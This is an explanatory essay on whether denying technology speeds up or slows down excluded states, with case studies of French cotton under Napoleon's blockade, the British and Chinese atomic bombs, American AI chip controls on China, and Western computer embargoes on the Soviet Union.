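# Technology denial and the independent weapons and chip programs of excluded states

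## How being refused technology could speed up or slow down a program

Technology denial means that a state or group of states refuses to supply a technology to a particular state while others may have it. Governments do this mostly through export controls, which are laws that require companies to get a licence before selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep strategic goods from communist countries. Suppliers of nuclear equipment formed their own group after India's 1974 nuclear test. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

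An excluded state can go without, find another seller, smuggle, or turn to indigenization, which means replacing foreign technology, parts and know-how with its own. Critics of denial think indigenization is the usual result, and that a refusal produces an independent rival sooner than trade would have. Goswami comes close to this view in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, and concludes that the main effect of denial may be to split world technology markets and speed up the creation of alternatives. But Goswami also says that denial works when several countries jointly hold the supply chain, the excluded state cannot easily build up its own capabilities, and no other partner will sell.

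Many states have built a technology after being refused it, but that sequence alone does not show how the refusal affected their progress. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, and the refusal could have delayed the test by years, brought it forward by years, or made no difference. Judging the effect requires a baseline, which is what the excluded state would probably have built, and when, had the supplier not refused. This baseline has to be estimated because it cannot be observed. The refusal caused a delay if the capability arrived later than in the baseline, and a speed-up if it arrived earlier. For example, a state that succeeds eight years after a refusal has lost two years if it would have taken six with help, and gained two if it would have taken ten.

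Comparing a state's program before and after the refusal does not isolate the refusal's effect, since most programs grow anyway. Much also depends on the plants, machines, trained people and documents the state holds when it loses its supplier. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans sensibly recommends that what-ifs keep to a "minimal rewrite" of events. He points out that imagining Iraq's bomb project running undisturbed through the 1990s requires removing the invasion of Kuwait, which was driven by Saddam Hussein's own needs and personality. For denial, the smallest rewrite is usually that the supplier keeps selling on roughly the old terms, and rarely that it hands over everything.

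### How a refusal could help

The oldest argument that exclusion can be good for a producer is the economists' case for protecting infant industries. A new factory's goods are poor and expensive at first, and it improves by making more of them. If better foreign goods are available, few people buy the factory's goods, and it never makes enough to improve. A tariff keeps the foreign goods out. A foreign export ban has the same effect, and the excluded government does not have to impose it on its own buyers.

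A chip designer that can order from the best factory in the world has little reason to use its engineers' time on a mediocre local one. If the best factory refuses its orders, the designer has to send people to the local plant, share test results and put up with failures, and the plant learns while the designer bears the losses. There is some evidence of this in China. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* that importers affected by a 2007 American rule did not replace the lost goods with imports from other countries, but they and their domestic suppliers applied for many more patents. Patents measure effort, though, and do not show when a working product arrived.

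Bombs have no home market from which a ban could remove foreign competitors, but money and political rank matter to weapons programs as much as to any industry. A ministry that was previously refused funds may get them once imports stop, along with priority access to the country's engineers. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) describes something similar in Iraq, where Israel's bombing of the unfinished Osiraq reactor in 1981 pushed Saddam from vague intentions to a dedicated weapons project and stirred his scientists' pride. The case is at best an analogy, because Iraq was responding to an attack rather than a refusal of technology.

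### How it could hurt

Buying a foreign machine saves a country from having to invent it, and the engineers who come to install it bring a good deal of knowledge as well. Much of that knowledge is tacit skill learned on the job, which spies cannot get by stealing drawings. When the engineers go home, the local staff have to discover by trial and error what an engineer might have told them in an afternoon.

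Substitutes also tend to cost more and do less. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American controls raised both the cost and the uncertainty of AI development in China. Making substitutes takes engineers away from other work, too. An engineer might spend three years copying a pump that a foreign firm lists in its catalogue.

Working around a restriction can produce useful technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have slower connections than the unrestricted model. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) says its engineers wrote software that compensated for the slow connections. Better-supplied competitors did not have to spend time on this, but they also did not end up with the software.

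A ban can easily help and harm a program at the same time. It may rid a local machine-builder of foreign competitors but also cut off the foreign bearings the company needs.

### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

The effect of clearing foreign goods from a home market is easiest to see in Napoleon's ban on British imports. Britain mechanized cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century and France lagged far behind, with an estimated 900 spinning jennies in 1790 against Britain's 18,000. Napoleon's navy was too weak to blockade British ports, so from 1806 he closed the Continent's ports to British goods. Smugglers found ways around the ban. His troops held the North Sea coast fairly well, but Spain and the Mediterranean stayed open to British traders. As a result, northern France got a great deal of protection from British yarn and southern France got little, for military reasons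 unrelated to cotton.

In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, the economist Réka Juhász (2015) used this accident as a test. She used shipping records to work out the shortest route from London to each French department, or district, before and during the wars, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average effective distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then used difference-in-differences, a method that estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Because every department was affected to some degree, she compared those where the distance rose a lot with those where it rose little, looking at how the number of mechanized spindles per thousand inhabitants changed between 1803 and 1812 in 88 departments.

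Over those nine years the French Empire went from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and the growth came mostly where the route to London had lengthened most. A department at the 75th percentile of the shock was predicted to add more capacity than one at the 25th, by about as much as the average department's entire capacity in 1812. Wool spinning and leather, which depended less on trade with Britain, did not show this pattern. Each extra spindle that protection had brought by 1812 led to two or three in 1840 and five or six in 1887. In the version in the *American Economic Review*, Juhász (2018) also reports higher industrial output per head in the favoured regions into the second half of the century, but not later.

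This is good evidence that shelter from competitors can start an industry. It is much weaker evidence about denial, because Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers before, during and long after the blockade, until 1843. Only access to the French market changed in 1806. France already had blueprints, machine-builders and a few British engineers, but had fallen behind without the shelter. A comparison between regions also cannot show what France as a whole would have done without the blockade, since some of the northern gain may be business that southern mills lost. Juhász responds that most other countries on the Continent still had much smaller spinning industries in 1850.

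In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the blogger pseudoerasmus (2016) accepts the result but doubts that it was a success story. France kept banning British textiles until 1860. In the late 1850s, according to figures the post takes from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, French spinners produced about 40 percent as much per worker as British ones, and French yarn and cloth cost about 25 percent more. After half a century of protection, the French industry was large but backward, and the protection may be part of why it was backward.

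Having the machines also did not guarantee using them well. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, found that productivity varied widely in 1806 among French spinning mills, whose early owners had chosen even the number of floors almost at random. Productivity rose 82 percent by 1840, largely because badly organized mills closed and better ones opened.

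In the AEA's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász cautions that the lesson applies only to countries behind the technological frontier, and that multinational firms now move technology and people much more easily. The second caution has less force for an excluded state, because denial is meant to stop those movements.

### What to look for in a case

The date of first independent capability, when a state first produces a working example by its own means, is only a partial measure of a refusal's effect. Newspapers report this date, but a single laboratory specimen is enough to set it. The quantity and quality available in the meantime also matter, counting imports and stockpiles as well as home production. A refusal could well bring forward a country's first home-made chip and still leave it with fewer and worse chips for ten years.

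The leverage a supplier keeps by continuing to sell is harder to measure. It can threaten to cut off a state that depends on it for fuel, parts or repairs, but it loses that threat once it has cut off everything. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civil nuclear programs make a state seeking nuclear weapons more vulnerable to sanctions and easier to watch.

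Even with the right measures, the cases that come to mind are a skewed sample. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to halt weapons programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The deterred governments depended on the United States, while those that went ahead and were sanctioned were insulated regimes with less to lose. Anyone who studies only the sanctioned regimes will conclude that pressure is useless, or even that it caused the determination they already had.

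People also forget the programs that failed. Hymans counts seven dedicated bomb projects begun before 1970, all of which succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten begun since, three had succeeded by 2012, and those took about 17 years on average. Libya bought everything the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had to offer, but inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

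Hymans blames this slowdown on bullying management. When the head of Iraq's centrifuge team promised a first machine in a year, though he privately expected it to take two, his boss gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first run. Hymans mostly does not attribute the slowdown to export controls, because they became formidable only in the 1990s, some twenty years after it began. Most of the later projects also belonged to developing countries, so the drop in success does not isolate the effect of controls or any other single factor.

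Officials of an excluded state have good reason to describe a humiliation followed by a triumph, because the foreign refusal excuses the delays and they can claim the success as their own. People on the other side have interests too. Liu and colleagues quote Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary who ran the controls, saying that "export controls are working". They also quote René Haas, head of the chip-design company Arm, warning that the controls force other ecosystems to grow up, which would lose his company customers.

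A formal ban may also fail to keep the technology out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the American chip controls alone provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through third countries, or stop a barred customer from renting the same computing power. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, many users in a restricted country could still use such chips through data centres abroad in January 2026. A program's progress under a ban therefore doesn't prove self-reliance if it depends on smuggled or rented equipment.

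### How states make bomb material

Most of the work in building an atomic bomb goes into getting a few kilograms to a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. The isotopes are chemically alike, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Older gaseous-diffusion plants pushed uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and used enormous amounts of electricity. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that drives the heavier molecules towards its wall. Centrifuge plants are much smaller, use much less electricity and are easier to hide, but they need thousands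 of linked machines with rotors that can survive extreme speeds. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so suppliers guard them closely.

Some of the uranium-238 in a reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Technicians then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically behind heavy shielding, a step called reprocessing. A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium, so the state does not need to enrich uranium to fuel it.

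### How companies make AI chips

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200 or Huawei's Ascend, is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Designers lay out its billions of switches with specialized software, and a factory prints the design on a disc of silicon, layer by layer, by lithography. Light projects the circuit pattern onto a sensitive coating, and chemicals etch it in. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, print the finest patterns. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of a longer wavelength and need several passes to print patterns nearly as fine. Each pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before.

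Errors in printing lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer with room for 60 large accelerators produces 48 working chips at a yield of 80 percent and 18 at 30 percent, but costs about the same either way. A chipmaker can therefore announce an advanced chip years before it can make many of them at an acceptable cost.

The finished chip is of little use if data reach it too slowly, so manufacturers mount stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside it in the same package. HBM is a separate product with its own difficulties. At the start of 2026, Chinese companies were producing an older generation, HBM2, and had announced plans to ship the next, HBM3, that year.

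Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of accelerator chips or more, joined by fast networks in data centres that use a lot of electricity. A country with weaker chips can partly compensate by connecting more of them, if its factories can make enough chips and memory, but this takes extra electricity and programming.

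## Britain's and China's atomic bombs after their allies stopped helping, 1946 to 1967

Britain and China both built atomic bombs after an ally had stopped helping them, but they started from very different positions. When the United States cut Britain off in 1946, Britain had scientists who had worked on the first bombs but no plants for making bomb material. China had too few engineers who knew how to finish its half-built plants after the last Soviet nuclear specialists left in 1960.

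### The British bomb

Britain began serious work on a bomb before the United States did, and in 1943 it merged that work into the much larger American project. About two dozen scientists from the British side went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs. The British government expected to go on sharing results after the war. But in August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which barred American officials from sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any other country. Few of the congressmen who voted for it knew what their wartime leaders had promised Britain, because the promises were secret.

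The British program was already under way by then. In December 1945 the government had approved a reactor to make plutonium, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers under the prime minister, Clement Attlee, secretly decided to build a bomb, partly because they did not want to depend on an American monopoly. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design work. He and his colleagues remembered a good deal from Los Alamos, but the Americans had shown the British little of their plutonium reactors, so British engineers had to work out much of the production on their own. Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the north-west coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after the ministers' decision.

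With American help Britain would probably have had bombs sooner, but they might have been made in the United States. In 1949 the two governments discussed a plan in which American factories would make most of the bombs and Britain would receive a share. The talks collapsed in early 1950, after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The American refusal to help therefore seems to have pushed Britain towards a more complete industry of its own, which was useful in later bargaining. Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, and in 1958 Congress amended the law and the Americans resumed sharing weapon designs.

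### What the Soviet Union supplied to China

Mao Zedong's government decided to build a bomb in January 1955. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) attributes the decision largely to American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the first Taiwan Strait crisis. China had some good physicists who had trained in Europe and the United States, but hardly any of the industry that a bomb requires. Because of a Western embargo, only the Soviet Union could supply what was missing.

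*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants to trace what nuclear help the Soviet Union gave China and why. Shen and Xia argue that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not want China to have the bomb and helped because he needed Mao's political support. In October 1954, while Khrushchev was still fighting for power after Stalin's death, Mao asked him for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev told him China did not need them and offered a small research reactor instead. In June 1957 Khrushchev's rivals in Moscow tried to remove him, and Mao quickly took his side. By October of that year the Soviet Union had agreed to help with the bomb.

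China and the Soviet Union signed six nuclear agreements. Two covered finding and mining uranium, one covered nuclear physics, two covered building a nuclear industry, and one, dated 15 October 1957, covered weapons. In the weapons agreement, the Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints, uranium enrichment equipment, enough uranium gas to start up the enrichment plant, sample missiles, and help with designing a test site. A supplementary agreement in September 1958 set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for the industrial projects.

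China got much of this aid. At the end of 1957, two trains with 60 railway cars brought R-2 missiles, an improved version of the German V-2, and more than a hundred Soviet soldiers and technicians to teach their use. China's first research reactor began working in June 1958, along with a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa, 2019) adds that the Soviet Union sent two kinds of enrichment equipment: gaseous diffusion machines and an apparatus with 250 tons of magnets, which it had dismantled at its leading nuclear institute in Moscow.

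Soviet advice and training probably mattered as much as Soviet equipment. Estimates of the number of Soviet specialists who worked on China's nuclear program range from 640, in Russian sources, to more than a thousand, as a Chinese vice-minister recalled. About 260 Chinese trained in nuclear engineering and design, in China or the Soviet Union. China's main nuclear institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when the physicist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived as an adviser in May 1957. By the time he left in November 1959, it had 6,000, according to its former head, though this figure presumably includes many people who were not physicists.

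The Soviet Union also limited what it shared with China. The weapons specialists who lectured there in the summer of 1958 could discuss only a bomb designed in 1951, and each only the part he was responsible for. Moscow rejected a proposal to share a newer design and refused to provide material on nuclear submarines. When a Soviet missile general asked whether he could teach anything beyond the equipment already delivered, his commander told him not to answer the Chinese at all. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who ran China's program, concluded that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead and let China copy their outdated equipment.

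Khrushchev later claimed to have kept no secrets from the Chinese. Shen and Xia call this an exaggeration. They cite a study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng of China's National University of Defense Technology, which lists the enrichment plant and its porous barriers among the technologies the Soviet Union did not fully transfer. The study's finding is consistent with the shipments Ichikawa describes if the Soviets sent working machines but not the know-how to make more.

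### How the help ended

In August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the rival government in Taiwan, without warning Moscow. The Soviet Union then had to threaten nuclear retaliation on China's behalf. During an air battle in the crisis, an American-made Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding, and the Chinese put off Soviet requests to examine it. When they handed it over months later, the heat-seeking sensor was missing. Khrushchev decided to delay delivery of the promised bomb model.

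The Soviet side stalled for a while. It asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the model, declared the storeroom insecure, then approved it after the Chinese tightened security. According to a Russian oral history, the model and its papers sat in sealed railway cars for about half a year, guarded day and night, while officials waited for an order to send them.

The order to send China a bomb never came. On 26 June 1959 a Soviet diplomat gave China's premier, Zhou Enlai, the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June. The Soviet leaders wrote that they were negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Americans and the British in Geneva, and that news of a bomb on its way to China might wreck the talks. They proposed to reconsider the matter later. They argued that China would lose nothing by waiting, because their experts thought it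 would need at least two more years to produce any bomb material and would not need the technical data until then.

In the letter, Moscow withheld only the model and the data, and it offered to concentrate Soviet experts on building China's nuclear industry, including the production of bomb material. The specialists stayed for another year, although Moscow slowed deliveries and tightened the rules on what they could say. The Chinese took the letter as a betrayal. They named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter, and the museum reports that project workers wore badges with the number.

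The complete break came in the summer of 1960, after the quarrel between the two parties had spread to ideology and foreign policy. Moscow recalled the experts at China's main nuclear institute in June and eight more at the nuclear design institute on 6 July. The five installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left on 8 July, and by 23 August every Soviet specialist in the nuclear industry had gone home. They took important blueprints with them, though some left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues.

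The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 industrial projects. By September 1960, nine were complete. The mechanical designs were finished or nearly finished for 16, and most of the equipment had arrived for 13. Nine projects later shut down altogether because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials. Shen and Xia add that Chinese engineers often had to start a project over because they had not yet mastered its key technology.

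### Finishing the work during a famine

In July 1959, a few weeks after the letter, Zhou told the officials in charge that China would start again on its own and allow eight years to build the bomb. The ministry that ran the nuclear industry planned to make a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five, and have bombs in stock in eight. Zhou also told the ministry to cut back some programs and concentrate on the urgent ones.

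China's largest choice was between uranium and plutonium, and it had begun building plants for both. According to China's official nuclear history, quoted by Ichikawa, the Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant was basically complete when Soviet support ended. At the plutonium reactor in Jiuquan, workers had only dug the pit and poured the foundation, and nobody had yet decided on the reprocessing plant. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article that credits the program's success mainly to good management, dates the decision to favour uranium to April 1960 and attributes it chiefly to the slow progress at Jiuquan. China later stopped construction at Jiuquan.

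The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivize farming and industrialize at high speed, began in 1958 and caused a famine that killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people. The weapons program's own staff went hungry. Work at the research base in the north-west became extremely slow, and an order to make the Soviet equipment "more Chinese" slowed it further. An earlier campaign against so-called rightists had sent 30 percent of Peking University's physics graduates to the countryside.

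By 1961 some leaders doubted that China could afford to continue, but Mao insisted. On 16 July the party's Central Committee ordered other ministries to transfer to the nuclear ministry 86 senior researchers and engineers, 14 directors and party secretaries of factories and mines, two technical schools, and a team of experienced shaft-diggers from the coal ministry. It also gave the nuclear ministry a hospital for its sick and priority at several factories, and put all its freight on military transport. In November 1962 Zhou took charge of a special committee of seven vice-premiers and seven ministers whose job was to speed up the test.

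The Lanzhou plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, three and a half years after the Soviet installers had left it supposedly almost finished. Part of the delay came from problems that the Soviet specialists might have solved quickly, and part came from the famine. On 16 October 1964 China exploded a uranium bomb with the force of 22,000 tons of TNT at Lop Nur, in its western desert. The program had cost about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, much of it spent during the famine.

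China launched its first short-range ballistic missile on 5 November 1960, less than eleven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear specialists went home. The missile was a copy of the Soviet R-2, so its launch cannot reasonably be credited to what China did on its own in those weeks.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union never meant to give China a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon in which an atomic explosion sets off the fusion of light atoms. The recall of Soviet experts therefore affected the timing of China's hydrogen bomb less than that of its atomic bomb. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) recounts how Liu Jie, a senior official in the nuclear ministry, asked the head of the Soviet team how the two weapons differed and got no satisfactory answer. Liu concluded that China would have to work out the theory itself and could not wait until the atomic bomb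 was finished to start. A separate group, which later grew to nearly 40 people, began this work in December 1960.

The group's difficulties show how hard it is to work without a supplier. Some of the researchers spent about a year on an incomplete Soviet design for a weaker kind of weapon before deciding that it was no use to them. Others got special permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library, and reportedly carried them off in jeeps. They read them all and found one relevant sentence, which credited the American physicist Edward Teller with a brilliant idea but did not describe it.

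In November 1964 Liu, by then the minister, told Zhou that the hydrogen bomb would take three to five more years. Zhou thought five years was too long, and the ministry set a target of 1968. China tested the principle on 28 December 1966 and dropped a full-sized bomb of 3.3 megatons from an aircraft on 17 June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic test. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union almost four. China had the advantage of knowing that others had done it. The team also moved the full-sized test forward from October to July to get ahead of France, which it expected to test that year.

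Zhang describes this as an achievement without foreign help. As far as anyone knows, the decisive ideas were China's own, but Soviet experts had helped design the production line for the bomb's fusion fuel in 1958. Fuchs, the former Los Alamos physicist who had moved to East Germany after a British prison sentence, may also have helped. According to the museum's account, he spent the summer of 1959 going over bomb designs with Qian Sanqiang, the head of China's nuclear institute. Zhang mentions only that some accounts describe a meeting at which Fuchs may have shared his thoughts.

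### How much time China lost

Forecasts by several officials on both sides are the best available guide to the baseline. The table lists them beside the actual dates.

| When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 1957 | China's nuclear ministry planned a small but complete nuclear industry before 1962 | Enriched uranium in January 1964, plutonium in September 1968 |
| June 1958 | Mao thought ten years enough for atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles | Atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, full-range flight of an intercontinental missile in 1980 |
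| September 1958 | The Soviet and Chinese governments agreed to complete the industrial projects in 1959 or 1960 | Nine of 30 complete in September 1960 |
| June 1959 | Soviet experts expected bomb material in two years at the earliest | Four and a half years |
| July 1959 | The ministry's timetable after the letter allowed five years to master the technology and eight to have bombs in stock | First test after five years and three months |
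| November 1964 | Liu Jie expected a hydrogen bomb in three to five years | Two years and seven months |

Mao's forecast that China would have the bomb in ten years is a poor measure of the program's speed, though it is often used as one. He made it when Soviet aid was at its height, and in the same speech he expected China to overtake the Soviet economy in seven years and the American one in ten. Beating the forecast by four years therefore does not show that losing the aid helped.

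The Soviet forecast of June 1959 is more useful because it came from engineers working on the plants. If they had stayed, Lanzhou might have produced bomb material in mid-1961. China took nine months to get from uranium to a test in 1964, and at that pace it would have tested a bomb in the spring of 1962, two and a half years earlier than it did. But the experts' estimate of two years was a minimum, large construction projects usually run late, and the famine would have hurt the program even if all the Soviet engineers had stayed. A delay of one to two years seems a fair guess, though the evidence would also fit a few months.

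Most of that delay probably came from the recall of 1960 and the missing equipment. The Soviet refusal to supply a bomb model, which gave the project its name, may have added surprisingly little. The Chinese finished the theoretical design in March 1963 and carried out a full rehearsal without uranium in November, before Lanzhou had produced any highly enriched uranium. With a Soviet blueprint, the designers would have finished earlier but waited longer for the uranium. If the engineers at Lanzhou had stayed and the uranium had come in 1961, the lack of a blueprint would have mattered much more.

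### Whether anger made up for it

Some evidence suggests that the refusal spurred the Chinese on. In July 1960 Nie wrote to Mao that the Soviet stranglehold was infuriating, but that the pressure might become "the impetus for developing our science and technology". He thought that years of Soviet designs and imported factories had created a habit of asking for help. Two weeks later Mao told a party conference that it was just as well that Khrushchev had refused, since the debt would have been hard to repay. Shen and Xia acknowledge that the break may have strengthened Mao's determination to have an independent bomb.

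Determination could have brought the bomb forward only by giving the program people, money or effort that it would not otherwise have received. The Central Committee's order of July 1961 added experienced managers and privileges that the program badly needed, and the Soviet refusal may well explain some of them. But the program already had priority before the refusal. In April 1956, when Soviet help was growing and nobody expected it to stop, the same committee had ordered more than 10,000 people into nuclear work, including 2,462 new university graduates and 5,055 workers.

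In the same letter, Nie warned Mao that self-reliance would take more money and sometimes more time, but argued that it would build up China's own abilities and free the country from the control of others. Even at the height of their anger, Chinese leaders were looking for other suppliers. Nie proposed collecting more scientific and technical intelligence from capitalist countries, and Zhou advised buying essential materials from the West and getting whatever China could not buy "through other means".

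### Whether the earlier aid made the bomb possible

Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal of equipment and specialists may have slowed China considerably but came far too late to stop the program. They also conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements, because these ranged from uranium mining through enrichment to the test itself and Chinese industry was weak in the mid-1950s.

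The difference in when China's two routes produced bomb material supports them. China had highly enriched uranium from Lanzhou, which the Soviets had nearly finished, three and a half years after the recall. At Jiuquan, where the Soviets had only laid the foundations, it took eight years, until September 1968, to produce weapons-grade plutonium. The comparison isn't clean, because the Chinese put Lanzhou first and stopped work at Jiuquan for a time, but they did so largely because of how far the Soviets had got at each site. Measuring only the time to the first test in 1964 leaves out the four more years China waited for its second bomb material.

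Chinese official history instead treats Soviet aid as incomplete and unreliable, and credits Chinese scientists working alone. Ichikawa wrote partly to correct this account, using letters to Soviet leaders from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and the ministers responsible for the industry. In April 1954, months before Khrushchev's offer of a reactor, they proposed giving China enough equipment to put it ahead of France in experimental physics, and called this only a first step. The letters show what Soviet scientists wanted to send, which Moscow did not always approve, but together with the list of deliveries they make it hard to call the aid minor.

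*China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, was long the standard history, and its view falls somewhere in between. Publishers Weekly's review summarizes that view as saying the Soviets played a critical role at the beginning and the Chinese did most of the work without foreign help. Both claims can be true alongside Shen and Xia's verdict, because a program can do most of its own work and still have needed outside help to make that work possible. Pollack's 1988 review of the book, *The course of Chinese nuclear development*, calls the Soviet withdrawal sudden and disruptive, which also fits a program that had been relying on Soviet help.

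*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disagrees most directly, arguing that China did not depend on Soviet aid and that the aid even hindered it in the longer run. It cites the same study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng that Shen and Xia use as evidence of setbacks, but concludes from it that the program was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets had left. By then, though, China had the reactor, the trained staff and most of the Lanzhou plant, so staying on course doesn't show that it could have reached a test without Soviet help. The article's main example of Soviet failure is that the Soviets never handed over the initial designs for the research reactor. This is also weak evidence, because they supervised the reactor's construction, fixed the faults in its equipment, and left it working.

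The article is more convincing on management. Following Hymans, it argues that Nie let his scientists run their own work while other leaders shielded them from Mao's campaigns. That helps explain why China made good use of what the Soviets left. The article also rightly rejects the Soviet boast that the aid had saved China 15 years, since the officials who made it had good reason to exaggerate. Nobody has produced a good estimate of how long China would have taken without Soviet help.

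### What Moscow gave up

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to provide the bomb model a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the Chinese project and left Moscow without any leverage. His criticism was reasonable, since in 1959 the Chinese still needed Soviet engineers, enrichment equipment and uranium gas, and Khrushchev could have made each delivery depend on good behaviour. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* shows that the aid had given him some influence. In December 1957 China publicly supported his proposal for a halt to nuclear tests, though it was planning tests of its own. In October 1960, two months after the last specialists had left, its foreign ministry told Chinese embassies that China could not agree to his plans for disarmament.

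Even with more leverage, Khrushchev might not have been able to stop China from testing a bomb. When the Soviets asked for China's view on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, the Chinese replied that they expected the equipment for making the "final products", as agreed. Mao wanted a bomb of his own and had no interest in Soviet protection. Continued supplies would have given Khrushchev more influence over a test, but would also have made it possible sooner. When the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests in August 1963, Zhou called it a huge swindle, and 14 months later China carried out its first test in the open air, from a steel tower.

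## Computers refused to the Soviet Union and France, 1949 to 1991

While the Soviet Union was limiting the nuclear technology it gave China, the United States and its allies were restricting electronics sales to the Soviet Union through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom existed from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, Japan and most of NATO, and no treaty bound them. Their delegates met in Paris to agree on the lists of restricted goods, which included computers and software.

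The embargo still allowed many exports. The Soviet Union got its first Western computer, a British Elliott 802, in 1959. Members could ask CoCom for exceptions, and in the 1970s these ran into the thousands each year. The line between permitted and restricted computers also moved as technology improved. According to State Department records, during the thaw in East-West relations the president quadrupled the processing rate up to which officials could approve sales without a full case-by-case review. In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a paper for the Hoover Institution's History Lab, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) report that American officials denied fewer than 5 percent of licence applications for exports to the Soviet Union in 1978. The controls were probably stricter than that figure suggests, since companies seldom apply for a licence they expect to be refused.

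### From original designs to copies of IBM

Soviet engineers began work on a computer called the MESM in 1948 and had it running in 1951, two years after the first British computer of its type and one year after the first American ones. No other country in continental Europe had yet built one. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, judges the MESM close to the state of the art. Its designers knew Western work mainly from technical journals.

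The Soviet Union then fell behind, which Goodman attributes largely to its leaders wanting computers for scientific and engineering calculations. In the United States, companies that already sold cash registers and typewriters found a much larger market in payrolls, stock lists and other office work. The Soviet Union had no such companies. It made perhaps 3,000 M-20 computers, including the transistorized version, over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The transistorized M-20 arrived in late 1964, six years after the first large commercial transistor computer in the United States. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

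Owners of Soviet computers had to write most of their own programs and do their own repairs. Over time they altered their machines so much that two owners of the same model often could not share a program.

By the early 1960s, Soviet economic planners wanted computers for record-keeping throughout the country. They needed a family of compatible machines, so that a railway yard that outgrew a small computer could move its programs to a larger one. The first attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program, and factories probably made fewer than 1,000. IBM launched its own compatible family, the System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

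The Soviet leadership changed course in 1967 with a resolution that, according to Cappiello's thesis *Minding the Gap*, made imports of foreign computers part of a plan to jump-start Soviet production. That December an official announced a new family of computers, usually called Ryad, which the Soviet Union developed with its East European allies. They chose to make it compatible with IBM's System/360, which would let Ryad's owners use programs that had taken tens of thousands of working years to write. Goodman saw no effective way for the West to withhold these programs, because IBM had thousands of customers worldwide and several East European countries had legally bought small and medium System/360s.

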